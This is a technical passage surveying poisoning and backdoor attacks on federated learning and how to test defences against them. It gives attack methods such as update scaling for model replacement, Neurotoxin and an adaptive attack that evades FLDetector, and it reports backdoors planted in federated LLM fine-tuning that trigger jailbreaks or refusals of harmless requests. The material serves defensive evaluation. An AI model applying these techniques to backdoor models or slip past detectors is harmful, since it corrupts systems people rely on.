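The simplest untargeted data-poisoning attack keeps the inputs and changes their labels. In the fixed form, with $C$ classes numbered from 0 to $C-1$, an example labelled $y$ gets the label $C-1-y$. On CIFAR-10, this relabels aeroplanes as trucks and cats as frogs. If $C$ is odd, the rule leaves the middle class unchanged, so Shejwalkar and colleagues give $C-y$ instead. Their formula would assign class 0 the nonexistent label $C$, so an implementation has to handle class 0 separately.

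In the dynamic form, the attacker trains a substitute model on whatever clean data it has and gives each example the false label to which this model assigns the lowest probability. The attack is weaker if the substitute has a different architecture from the real model. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that neither form was better on every dataset.

"Label flipping" can also mean a targeted attack. Zhang and colleagues list random, inverse and single-target versions, and their benchmark uses the single-target one.

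A false label produces a larger update because the model's prediction is further from it. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, which is 0.09 for the true label and 4.6 for a false one. The gradient with respect to the model's ten output scores is about 14 times as long with the false label (1.34 against 0.09). No label can make this gradient longer than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A flipped example is already close to that limit, so an attacker who wants a much larger update needs more examples.

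More poisoned examples mean more local training steps in the wrong direction. When Shejwalkar and colleagues added data with flipped labels on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, both the length of the update and the resulting model's loss rose steadily. To obtain enough data, their attacker pools the examples of all compromised clients, then adds random noise to copies of them. Against plain averaging of client updates on CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 poisoned examples per compromised client, while an honest client had about 50. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, a large dataset also gives the attacker a larger share of the average.

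Robust aggregation rules limit how much flipped data helps the attacker. A large poisoned dataset still works against norm bounding, which leaves the update's direction unchanged. Against Multi-Krum, the most effective poisoned dataset was about as large as an honest client's, since a larger one makes the update stand out. The attacker adjusts the amount of flipped data much as a model-poisoning attacker adjusts the step length $\gamma$. Searching for the most damaging examples is less practical. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an earlier result in which one such search took about ten days on part of MNIST and still produced an ineffective attack.

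### Triggers and how to test for them

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated backdoors in centralised training, focusing on users who outsource training or download a finished model. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. For example, the attacker might label stop signs bearing a certain sticker as speed-limit signs.

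Tests of federated learning often use a plain square as the trigger. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), malicious clients put a 5 × 5 pixel square in the bottom right corner of an image and label the image as one fixed class. The attacker leaves the client's other examples unchanged, so that the model learns to respond to the square and still classifies ordinary images correctly. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, poisons 20 of every 64 examples in a training batch.

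Main-task accuracy cannot reveal such an attack. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars among its 60,000 images. If the test images contained them in the same proportion, a model that classified every green car as a bird would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Ordinary test images never contain an artificial square, so a perfect backdoor triggered by one might not reduce accuracy at all. Testers therefore measure the attack success rate separately, on inputs that contain the trigger.

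This works because the tester planted the backdoor and knows the trigger, which a server operator does not. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues proved in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) that checking whether a neural network agrees with a correct reference function on every input is NP-hard. This worst-case result does not rule out finding particular backdoors, but operators usually also lack a correct function to compare against.

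### Model replacement

Averaging dilutes a backdoor, because if one of ten clients trains on triggered images, its update makes up only a tenth of the average, and the other clients' updates pull the model back towards their own data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) found that a BadNets attack using only poisoned data failed completely on CIFAR-10. The model classified 10% of triggered images as birds, no more than the share that really were birds.

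Their alternative, model replacement, enlarges the update to cancel the dilution. The attacker first trains a model $X$ that performs well on both the main task and the backdoor. It wants the next global model to equal $X$. With the plain mean of $n$ updates and a server learning rate $\eta_s$, it must send

$$\Delta' = \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X - w_t) - \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \Delta_i \approx \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X - w_t).$$

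The approximation holds near the end of training, when the honest updates roughly cancel out. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round and used the equivalent of $\eta_s = 0.1$, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. An attacker who does not know $n$ or $\eta_s$ can raise the factor each time it takes part and check how well the backdoor works.

A single compromised client in a single round raised the backdoor's success to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. In repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. For a next-word predictor with about 80,000 clients, controlling eight was enough for 50% success on average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say data poisoning would need 400 clients in their introduction but 2.5% (about 2,000) in their results, which is at least 50 times as many.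 The image results rest on very little test material, because the researchers held out only three photographs for each backdoor and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them.

An update 100 times its natural length is easy to notice, and norm bounding shortens it again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also train $X$ with a modified loss,

$$\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}},$$

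where $L_{\text{class}}$ covers the main task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the server's detector would find the model. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attack adapted to norm bounding. If the limit is $M$ and the attacker plans to multiply its update by $\beta$, it keeps the update within $M/\beta$ during training. The enlarged update then just meets the limit, but the attacker can no longer replace the whole model at once if $X$ lies too far away.

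### Splitting the trigger

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), short for distributed backdoor attack, divides the trigger among several compromised clients. For instance, a 5 × 5 square can be cut into pieces of 2 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 2 and 3 × 3 pixels. Each client trains with its own piece, and the attacker later uses the whole square. Because every piece pushes the model towards the same wrong answer, the whole trigger can work better than any single piece, even though no client trained on it. The poisoned updates are also harder to notice.

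In one version, the attackers took part in every round and did not enlarge their updates. In the other, each attacker poisoned only once and multiplied its update by 100. Fifty rounds after the second kind of attack on MNIST, the distributed backdoor still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 21% for a backdoor that one client had inserted with the whole trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues matched the total number of poisoned pixels, but the comparison still favoured the distributed attack because its four clients submitted enlarged updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker submitted only one, in round 18.

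Dao and colleagues obtained the opposite result when the server chose clients at random. They compromised 10% of the clients and averaged the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. With the plain mean, the split trigger reached 38% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, while an undivided trigger with the same number of pixels reached 58% and 65%. Clients holding different pieces of the trigger seldom train in the same round when selection is random. When Dao and colleagues had the attackers take part together, as in the original experiments, the split trigger became more successful and lasted longer.

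### Rare inputs

A backdoor can also use inputs that occur naturally but rarely. Wang and colleagues call these edge cases and define them as examples whose probability under the ordinary data distribution is at most some small $p > 0$. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. For a sentiment classifier, they labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The victim does not have to add anything to the input, but the attack affects only the few people whose inputs match the edge case.

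Such a backdoor lasts because honest clients have hardly any examples that would correct it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of the rare images, correctly labeled. This weakened the attack on all five tasks, but it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare images. The attacker also needs to mix rare and ordinary examples, because the attack was weak when the attacker's dataset contained too few rare examples or only rare ones.

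Wang and colleagues built three versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker changes only the data. In the second, the attacker also keeps the local model within a fixed distance of the global one, pulling it back whenever training takes it too far. The third adds scaling, as in model replacement. On CIFAR-10, with one attack every ten rounds, the data-only version succeeded against norm bounding but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, because training on the poisoned data produced an unusually large update. With a carefully chosen distance limit, the second version succeeded against every defence they tried. Krum helped this version because, when it selects the attacker's update, that update replaces the global model without any scaling.

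Krum rejected the data-only attack, but when Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, it never selected any of their updates. A filter that excludes unusual updates also excludes honest clients with unusual data, so the model performs worse on inputs like theirs.

### How long a backdoor lasts

A compromised phone may take part in training only once, and training continues after it leaves. An attack's durability is how long the backdoor survives this further training. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, backdoors became less successful after the attacker's round, and they declined faster when the trigger resembled honest clients' data. For example, the backdoor triggered by green cars faded sooner than the one triggered by cars in front of striped walls.

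Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain the decline in terms of parameters. Suppose the backdoor depends on a higher value of one parameter. If the main task uses that parameter as well, honest updates may push it down again, and with each round the chance that it keeps its value shrinks. But most of the length of an honest gradient usually comes from a small share of the parameters. Neurotoxin avoids these. The attacker takes the combined gradient $g$ from the previous round, finds the $k$ per cent of parameters with the largest entries, and sets its own gradient to zero there at each training step:

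$$\hat g_j = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in \text{top-}k(g)$$

A small $k$, such as 1%, works best, because a larger one leaves the attacker too few useful parameters.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured a backdoor's durability by its lifespan, the number of rounds its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. They trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts with norm bounding, and the attacker controlled one client in each of 80 rounds. With a three-word trigger, the ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 123. With a single common word as the trigger, the lifespans were 32 and 122 rounds. In a separate test with a shorter attack, random noise added by the server cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 to 13 rounds and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41.

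Their definition of lifespan is ambiguous because the text uses the first round below the threshold, while the formula uses the last round above it. The two definitions give different results if a backdoor weakens and then recovers, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues also report that the original Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same dataset. In their own tests, Neurotoxin's advantage depended on whether the compromised clients shared a dataset. When their data differs, each compromised client avoids a different set of parameters, so their combined updates overlap more with the parameters that honest clients change.

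A backdoor can succeed often during an attack and still fade quickly afterwards. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with an undivided trigger, the success rate in the last 30 rounds of the attack was 58% with the plain mean and 60% with the median. After the attack, the backdoor lasted 263 rounds with the plain mean but only 6 with the median. A high server learning rate lets attackers insert a backdoor faster, but it also lets honest clients remove it faster.

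### Which attacks also alter the update

Most of the backdoor attacks above poison the data and also interfere with training or the finished update. Zhang and colleagues call these hybrid attacks. Dao and colleagues instead count DBA and edge-case attacks as data poisoning and the other two hybrids as model poisoning. What an attacker needs depends on which version of an attack they use.

| Attack | Change to the data | Change to training or to the update | Type |
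|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | False labels | None | Data poisoning |
| BadNets | Trigger and false label on some examples | None | Data poisoning |
| DBA | One piece of the trigger per client | Extra local training, and scaling in the one-off version | Mixed |
| Edge-case | Rare inputs with false labels | None in the first version, a distance limit in the second, scaling as well in the third | Data poisoning or mixed |
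| Model replacement | Backdoor examples | Scaling, and often a modified loss | Mixed |
| Neurotoxin | Backdoor examples | No change to the parameters that honest clients change most | Mixed |

Even without scaling, the DBA attack changes how compromised clients train as well as the data they use. On MNIST, these clients made ten passes over their data in each round, while honest clients made one.

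### Backdoors in federated language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune an existing large language model on private text. They usually train only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), clients train about 17 million parameters for a model with 6.7 billion.

Chen and colleagues tested three models with about seven billion parameters: LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ten clients with non-IID data took part in all 20 rounds. Up to four were compromised. These clients trained on poisoned text and multiplied their updates by 1.2, which makes the attack mixed. Chen and colleagues built triggers with five methods and tested four goals: answering harmful requests (jailbreaking), writing negative text, refusing harmless requests and misclassifying the sentiment of a sentence.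 They measured success with and without the trigger. The table gives the range of results across the five methods for LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

| Goal | Plain mean, no trigger | Plain mean, trigger | FLAME, trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 40–47% | 43–57% | 37–55% | 1–21% |
| Negative text | 0–3% | 44–92% | 49–88% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0–1% | 40–91% | 39–89% | 0–18% |
| Misclassification | 37–51% | 67–74% | 73–80% | 37–46% |

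The negative-text and refusal attacks planted clear backdoors, since the behaviour almost never appeared without the trigger. The jailbreak attack did not, because the model answered harmful requests nearly as often without the trigger as with it. When FedGraph filtered the updates, the rate without the trigger fell to 1% or less, so the poisoned clients had probably weakened the model's refusals in general. Reporting only the success rate with the trigger would have hidden this difference.

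FLAME hardly helped. In the negative-text test, it caught 16% of the malicious updates on average and wrongly rejected half of the honest ones. Chen and colleagues explain that malicious clients share a goal and send similar updates, while honest clients' updates are spread out, so a search for outliers tends to reject the wrong ones. FedGraph instead links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction and judges each client by its position in the resulting network. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) likewise reports that malicious and honest LoRA updates can be told apart. An attacker who knew about FedGraph could try to make the malicious clients' updates less alike.

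The damage to the main task makes these results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of about 256,000 with the plain mean. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that guesses uniformly among all the words and word fragments in its vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, which is at most about 152,000 for these three models. Either the fine-tuned model was worse than random guessing or the measurement went wrong. The experiments therefore show that federated fine-tuning can implant a trigger, but not that the backdoored model would be mistaken for a normal one.

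*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) also attacked federated fine-tuning of a LLaMA 2 model with seven billion parameters. Each client had 500 examples, 3% of which were for safety training. The rate of induced refusals rose with the share of malicious clients.

Because Chen and colleagues' attackers took part from the first round, the experiments do not measure the backdoor's durability either. Evidence on durability comes from centralised training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that representative backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a seven-billion-parameter model. A backdoor designed to persist had a success rate of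 80% after clean fine-tuning and 81% after a further 150 steps of clean reinforcement learning.

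## Running a test and reporting its result

A poisoning test compares training runs that differ only in the attack. Easy data, a weak attack or a lenient measure can make almost any defence look safe, so most of the work goes into ruling those out. In order, the tester:

1. fixes the threat model;
2. chooses the data, the split among clients, the model and the training algorithm;
3. trains without an attack to get a baseline;
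4. selects attacks that work in different ways, including at least one designed against the defence;
5. tunes each attack;
6. repeats every run with different random seeds;
7. varies the share of compromised clients;
8. reports all the results and settings, including what the defence costs when nobody attacks.

### Threat model and set-up

A usable threat model can be stated in a sentence or two. For example, the attacker wants to lower accuracy on all inputs, controls 20 of 100 clients, can change those clients' updates in every round, and knows the aggregation rule but not the honest updates. The threat model should also state whether the attacker poisons once, before training, or adapts in every round. The tester should write it down before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to choose an attacker that the defence happens to withstand.

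The data must be hard enough to classify for an attack's effect to show. Khan and colleagues ran Fang's attack on the trimmed mean with a fifth of the clients compromised. With FedAvg, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points on MNIST's handwritten digits and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. A defence tested only on MNIST may therefore do well because the digits are easy to classify. Khan and colleagues recommend testing on tasks of varying difficulty, preferably with data that real users produced. If the data are not already divided among clients, they recommend splitting them unevenly.

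The training algorithm also affects how much damage an attack does. An earlier study trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and Fang's attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues switched to FedAvg with carefully chosen settings and needed only 50 rounds, and the same attack cut accuracy from 98% to 96%. They explain that faster training leaves the attacker less time. A tester who uses a slow algorithm may therefore credit a defence with an improvement, or blame it for damage, that is really due to the choice of algorithm.

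The tester needs separate data for tuning settings and for reporting results. Khan and colleagues split each client's images into training, test and validation sets in a 10:1:1 ratio. They chose their settings using the pooled validation images and reported accuracy on the test images.

### Baselines

The most important baseline is the defence with no attack, because some defences lower accuracy as much as an attack would. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the plain mean and norm bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. A rule under which clients only vote on whether each parameter should go up or down reached 35.1%.

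Defences also add computing time. Zhang and colleagues timed them while training a small digit classifier. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the median had 15 to 53 times the overhead of the plain mean, and DnC had 735 times.

A second baseline is the plain mean with no attack, which shows how much accuracy the defence gives up. A third is the plain mean under attack. If an attack does not harm an undefended model, surviving it is not evidence that a defence works. This check can mislead, however, because some attacks, such as A Little Is Enough, can harm robust rules more than the plain mean. The tester should check such an attack against a rule it is known to defeat.

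Compromised clients also stop contributing honest data. If they make up a fifth of the clients, the model loses roughly a fifth of its training examples, and with non-IID data it may lose most examples of some class. One training run without those clients separates the effect of the missing data from the damage their updates do.

Only a tester has these baselines. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy under attack cannot know that it could have reached 85%. When an attack's effect is small, even a small error in the baseline matters. Their paper gives the unattacked accuracy on the Purchase shopping data as 85.4% in one place and 81.2% in another, a gap larger than many of the accuracy losses it reports.

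### A representative set of attacks

A set of attacks is representative if it covers the different ways a defence can fail under the chosen threat model. The number of attacks is a poor measure of this. For instance, Min-Max and Min-Sum use the same search with slightly different limits, so running both covers less than running one of them with a backdoor attack.

| What the attacker does | Examples | A defence fails if it |
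|---|---|---|
| Sends large random or reversed updates | Gaussian noise, sign flipping | leaves outliers in the average |
| Shifts all malicious updates slightly, in the same way | A Little Is Enough | prefers updates that lie close together |
| Copies one honest client | Mimic | discards honest clients with unusual data |
| Searches for the largest step that passes | Fang's attack, Min-Max | accepts updates far enough out to do harm |
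| Changes only the labels | Label flipping | accepts what honest software learns from false data |
| Plants a backdoor | BadNets, edge-case, model replacement | accepts updates that leave ordinary accuracy intact |

Zhang and colleagues list ten mechanisms, but one attack can combine several. They classify Fang's attack, for example, as both using statistics about honest updates and searching for an update that passes the defense. Counting the mechanisms in a set of attacks would therefore overstate how much the set covers.

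Even closely related attacks can lead to different conclusions about robustness. In the Fashion-MNIST test by Khan and colleagues, Fang's attack left the trimmed mean at 59%, while the later Dyn-Opt attack left it at 51%.

Published attacks were not designed for a new defence, so the tester also has to design an adaptive attack. Khan and colleagues did this for FLDetector, a defence that tries to identify and remove malicious clients. The server predicts each client's next update from the client's previous update and the latest change in the global model. It then removes the clients whose real updates differ most from the predictions over several rounds.

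Honest clients never match their predictions exactly, and the attack exploits the gap. Write $\hat\Delta_k$ for the predicted update of client $k$. A compromised client computes its own prediction and sends

$$\Delta'_k = \hat\Delta_k + r\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i \rVert,$$

where $p$ is a harmful direction and $r$ is the average gap across the $N$ clients. The malicious update is then no further from its prediction than a typical honest one.

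When the attack was not adaptive, FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without removing any honest ones. Against the adaptive attack, it missed malicious clients in all but one combination of dataset, algorithm and share of compromised clients. On FEMNIST it missed all of them, but it had also missed all of them when the attack was not adaptive, so that failure can't be attributed to the adaptive attack. A tester still has to measure the model's accuracy, because an update close enough to FLDetector's prediction to escape detection may barely affect the model.

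### Tuning, repeating and varying

Most attacks have a strength setting, and the published default may not suit the task being tested. Zhang and colleagues used the formula for A Little Is Enough to set the attack's strength. Averaged over all their defences, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the weak result on CIFAR-10 to the formula's small shift and conclude that the setting needs manual tuning. A reader who saw only the untuned result might conclude that CIFAR-10 models are immune to the attack.

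*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for such tests, automatically tunes the strength of the A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation attacks. In each round, it tries a range of strengths and keeps the one that moves the combined update furthest from the mean of the honest updates. This assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule and sees the honest updates. The largest deviation in one round also may not produce the worst final model, as explained in the section on model poisoning, so a tester should compare the tuned attack with a few fixed strengths over whole training runs.

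Data poisoning needs tuning too. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried both fixed and dynamic label flipping and reported the stronger one where the choice made a difference. Against Multi-Krum, they varied the poisoned dataset from half to three times the size of an average honest client's dataset, repeated the test ten times at each size to reduce the effect of chance, and reported the most damaging size.

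Results vary by chance with the initial parameters, the split of the data, the choice of compromised clients and the server's selection of clients in each round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 clients, of which the server picked ten at random per round. If one client is compromised, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that it takes no part in the last ten rounds, so two runs of the same attack can end quite differently. Using the same seeds with and without the attack prevents an easier split from being mistaken for a better defence. The final runs should use different seeds from the tuning runs, because the setting that looks strongest in tuning often does so partly by luck.

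A test should vary the share of compromised clients because a defence can hold up to a point and then collapse. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 48% on MNIST, average accuracy under Krum fell by about 35%, while FLTrust and DnC lost about 1%. More attackers do not always do more damage. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tried shares of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%, and under realistic conditions the success of several backdoors rose and fell irregularly. A test at a single share could have measured an unusually high or low success rate.

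Testing one defence on one dataset can take 210 runs. Tuning seven attacks at five strengths and three shares of compromised clients takes 105 runs with one seed, and rerunning each attack at its best strength for each share with five new seeds takes another 105. Some attacks are also slow to compute. For example, Fang's attack took 97 times as long as normal training in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The computing time probably explains why testers so often skip the tuning or the repetition, although skipping either makes the result much harder to interpret.

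### Measuring lost accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as the best accuracy reached in any round without an attack, minus the best reached in any round with one:

$$I = \max_t a_t^{\text{clean}} - \max_t a_t^{\text{attack}}$$

In an invented example, a model reaches 74% accuracy without an attack and stays there. Under attack, it peaks at 73% and ends at 50%. The attack impact is 1 point, but the loss in final accuracy is 24 points.

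Whether to report peak or final accuracy depends on whether the operator can return to an earlier model. An operator who saves the model after every round and has reliable labelled data can find and restore the most accurate one. Without such data, the operator will deploy the last model, because they can't tell that an earlier one was better. Clients could check the models on their own data, but compromised clients can report false accuracies.

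The choice of measure affects one of Shejwalkar and colleagues' main results, that the plain mean withstands a very small share of compromised clients. They note that a single malicious update can stop the undefended model from learning anything further. In their FEMNIST set-up, the server picks 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% are compromised, that is about three clients, and the server will pick at least one of them in about 89% of runs. Attack impact still includes the accuracy reached before the first malicious update. They put the loss at about 2 points in one passage and 10 in another, but final accuracy would probably have fallen much further.

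Final accuracy has its own weakness, because a single round may be unusually good or bad. Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore average over the last tenth of the rounds and report the spread around that average. If training lasts $T$ rounds and $m$ is a tenth of $T$, the two figures for any measure $s_t$ are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} s_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} (s_t - \mu)^2}.$$

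The printed version mislabels $\sigma$ as a variance, although the square root makes it a standard deviation. It also starts the sum one round too early without changing the divisor. In a run of 500 rounds, it adds 51 values and divides by 50, so a backdoor that always worked would score 102%.

The spread shows variation that the last round alone can't show. Suppose the invented model above alternates between 72% and 50% throughout the last tenth of training. Its average is 61% and its spread is 11 points. A model that stays at 50% has an average of 50% and no spread. Both end at 50%, but the first is still usable in half of those rounds.

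Measuring the spread between rounds does not replace repeating the run with other seeds. Consecutive rounds share almost all their parameters, so a run can be very steady and still be unrepresentative. A careful report gives the spread between rounds and the spread between seeds, and labels each, because readers will otherwise assume that any "±" refers to seeds.

Overall accuracy can also hide which classes or clients an attack harms. If an attack ruins the model's answers for a class that makes up 2% of the test examples, overall accuracy falls by no more than 2 percentage points. Khan and colleagues recommend also reporting accuracy for each class and each client, especially when the classes differ in size.

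### Measuring backdoors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Some triggered images may actually belong to the attacker's class (birds, in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests), so the tester should leave those out. As a baseline, the tester should also measure how often an unattacked model gives the attacker's answer on the remaining images.

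A test has to report main-task accuracy alongside the backdoor's success rate, because a backdoor is of little use in a model that nobody would deploy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested DBA, an attack that splits its trigger among clients, on the Purchase data. At one share of compromised clients, the backdoor succeeded often, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed. Judged by success rate alone, this failure would have looked like the attack's best result.

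Zhang and colleagues combine the two figures into one score, which they call targeted defence robustness:

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

The ideal defence score is 2, for a model that loses no accuracy and never gives the attacker's answer. The best defences reached about 1.75. The corresponding score for attacks adds the success rate to the accuracy ratio instead of subtracting it.

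A single score makes defences easy to rank, but it gives a one-point loss of relative accuracy the same weight as a one-point rise in attack success. A defence that keeps full accuracy but lets the backdoor succeed a quarter of the time scores 1.75, the same as one that blocks the backdoor completely but loses a quarter of its accuracy. A bank or a keyboard maker would be unlikely to consider these two defences equivalent.

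At the extremes, the score can rank a useless model above an accurate one with a backdoor. With ten equal classes and an unattacked accuracy of 80%, a model that always predicts the same class, other than the attacker's target, is right 10% of the time and scores $0.125 + 1 - 0 = 1.125$. A model that keeps the full 80% accuracy but has a backdoor that always works scores only $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

The formula also doesn't specify whether accuracy without an attack is measured with the plain mean or with the defence. If it is measured with the defence, any accuracy lost to the defence itself cancels out. Krum could then score close to 2 on a task where it halves accuracy, if the attack does no further harm. Reporting the separate figures avoids all these problems, and readers can still compute the score from them.

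### Averages and worst cases

After running several attacks, the tester has to summarise the results. In a second invented example, three attacks leave a model with 71%, 68% and 52% accuracy. The average is 63.7%, but an attacker who can choose among them will use the one that leaves 52%.

The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding two weak attacks that each leave accuracy at 71% raises the average to 66.6%, although the defence has not changed. The worst case stays at 52%, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it.

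González and colleagues build the worst case into their library. For each attack, the program records the best accuracy reached during training, and then it reports the lowest of these values:

$$\min_{\text{attacks } a} \; \max_{\text{rounds } t} \; \text{accuracy}_{a,t}$$

It repeats this for each number of compromised clients and each degree of difference between the clients' data, and displays the results as a grid. They chose the worst case because aggregation rules often do well against some attacks and badly against others. In their example, the trimmed mean, with two extra steps to make the updates more alike, held up well against the tuned version of A Little Is Enough but did poorly against two other attacks.

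Their measure uses the best round under the worst attack, so it would score the model that peaked at 73% and ended at 50% as 73%. Averaging over the last tenth of training instead of using the best round avoids this problem. The tester should also average over seeds before taking the minimum. Otherwise, one unlucky run can determine the result, which becomes more likely as the number of runs grows.

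Averaging results across types of bad update makes sense when no attacker is choosing them. González and colleagues include broken hardware and corrupted data among the causes of bad updates, and these faults are not aimed at a defence's weak point. An average weighted by how often each fault occurs would predict the typical loss. An attacker who doesn't know the defence may also choose a poor attack, but the threat model should state that assumption if the test relies on it.

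### Reporting

A report should give enough detail for a reader to rerun the test. Shejwalkar and colleagues come close for their CIFAR-10 experiment. They trained a nine-layer network for 1,000 rounds on images divided among 1,000 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and the server picked 25 clients per round. Each client made two passes over its data in batches of eight, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and shrank by 0.05% every round. Anyone repeating the experiment can check their setup against the reported accuracy of 86.6% without an attack.

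This check is useful. Khan and colleagues could not reproduce another defence's published accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at the published learning rate and had to use a rate ten times as high.

Attack settings are just as necessary to report. Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe their training set-up in detail but leave out the exact triggers, target labels, shares of poisoned data and scaling factors where these differ between attacks, so readers cannot tell whether a weak result comes from realistic conditions or from weak attack settings. González and colleagues keep the whole experiment in a single configuration file, which a tester can publish with the results.

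The table below is an example of a results table, and all its numbers are invented. The hypothetical test splits CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and every client takes part in all 500 rounds of FedAvg. The attacker knows the defence and sees every honest update. The tester tunes each attack separately for each column. Each entry is a percentage averaged over the last 50 rounds and five seeds, and "±" gives the standard deviation between seeds.

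| Run | Plain mean, 20% compromised | Defence, 10% compromised | Defence, 20% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (no clients compromised) | 76.0 ± 0.4 | 74.0 ± 0.5 | 74.0 ± 0.5 |
| Sign flipping | 38.5 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 0.5 | 73.1 ± 0.6 |
| A Little Is Enough | 66.2 ± 1.2 | 71.9 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 0.9 |
| Mimic | 74.9 ± 0.5 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 71.0 ± 0.8 |
| Min-Max | 41.2 ± 3.4 | 70.7 ± 0.8 | 64.5 ± 1.4 |
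| Label flipping | 70.3 ± 0.8 | 73.5 ± 0.5 | 72.6 ± 0.6 |
| Attack designed against the defence | 63.0 ± 1.1 | 65.4 ± 1.3 | 52.0 ± 2.4 |
| Square-trigger backdoor, main-task accuracy | 75.6 ± 0.4 | 73.9 ± 0.5 | 73.7 ± 0.5 |
| Square-trigger backdoor, attack success rate | 94.0 ± 1.8 | 6.0 ± 1.2 | 11.0 ± 2.7 |
| Same trigger on the unattacked model | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 2.1 ± 0.2 |

Such a table supports this statement: "On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, the attacker controlled 20 clients, knew the defence and saw every honest update. The most damaging of six untargeted attacks reduced accuracy from 74% to 52%, and the one backdoor tested succeeded on 11% of triggered images. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy by two points." It does not justify calling the defence "robust to poisoning".

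## Benchmarks that run many attacks against many defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, data and training settings for their own test, so published results are seldom comparable. A benchmark runs the same attacks against every defence on its list under the same training conditions, so readers can compare how much accuracy each defence loses. These comparisons don't show how well a defence would withstand an attacker who knows about it, because a fixed list contains few attacks designed against any particular defence.

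### FLPoison

Zhang and colleagues released the FLPoison benchmark in February 2025. It includes 15 attacks and 17 defences. Eight of the attacks are the untargeted model-poisoning attacks described earlier. The other seven involve poisoned data: label flipping, BadNets, DBA, edge-case, model replacement, Neurotoxin and alternating minimisation. In alternating minimisation, the attacker alternates between training the model to give the wrong answer and training it to keep the update inconspicuous.

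They ran every pair on MNIST, with 50 clients and a small network, and on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients and a larger one. All clients took part in every round. They trained with FedSGD and FedOpt, each on IID data and on a Dirichlet split, for a total of 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 settings.

Their tables give only averages, for one attack over all the defences or one defence over all the attacks. The next table shows the model's accuracy under each untargeted attack, averaged over the defences and the plain mean. The first two columns are also averaged over the two training algorithms.

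| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | MNIST, overall | CIFAR-10, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
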